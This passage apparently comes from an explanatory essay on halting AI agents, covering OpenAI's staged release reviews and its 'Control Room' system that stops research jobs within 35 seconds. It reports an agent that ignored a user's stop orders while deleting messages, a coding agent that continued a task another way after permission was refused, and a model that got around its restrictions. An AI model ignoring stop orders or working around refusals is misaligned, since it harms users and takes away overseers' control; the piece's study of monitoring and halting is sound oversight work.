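She noticed the problem quickly, but her veto was weak because her orders to stop went to the same model that was deleting the messages, and it didn't obey them. It kept deleting messages while she ran to the computer, and she would have to recover those if she could. A stop button has to work on the software that runs the model, so that the model can't ignore it.

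Agents can similarly fail to follow a user's refusals. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent that was supposed to ask for permission. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued the task another way, and he couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. Refusing a command doesn't show whether the user objects to that command or to the idea behind it, and the paper recommends that software let users specify which they mean.

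### OpenAI's reviews and its 35-second halt

OpenAI uses both methods on its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides safeguards into those for research, for use by staff and for release to the public. A model needs advance approval, through a review, before it moves from one stage to the next.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed moving approval even earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company wants these documents to develop into safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. It concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in other fields, because new abilities can appear at each level of capability.

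Approving a release resembles setting a standing rule, because one decision allows an enormous number of later actions. But OpenAI's reviewers have more evidence than the shop owner has when she sets her £50 limit. They can examine what the model did in a sandbox before staff use it, and what it did for staff before the public gets it. Each stage provides evidence while the possible harm is still limited, a little like staged output. That evidence is incomplete, since the public will make requests and attempt attacks that staff never tried.

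OpenAI can also stop a model while it is in research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI had practical reasons to build this system. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that a model had got around its restrictions and that an alert had not led to the expected stop.

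凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room works. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run and refuses the request if it doesn't. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI is working to make it immediate.

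Unlike Yue's messages, this order doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But it doesn't undo anything, and a command the agent has already started might keep running. OpenAI limits that danger by training models in an environment without internet access. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

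The 35 seconds also start only when a person or a monitor triggers the halt. If it takes ten minutes to notice a problem and decide what to do, the halt accounts for about 5 percent of the total delay. If a monitor triggers the halt within a second, the halt accounts for nearly all of the delay. Faster halting therefore matters most for problems that monitors can recognise without human help. For other problems, OpenAI would gain more from faster detection.

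Under Control Room, a job continues if nobody objects. But if Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again, so a model can't escape oversight by disabling it. A technical fault can also halt harmless research, but OpenAI can probably tolerate that more easily than a hospital or an emergency service could.

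The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public products have separate arrangements for emergencies, so a customer whose agent has started deleting her email can't rely on the 35-second limit.
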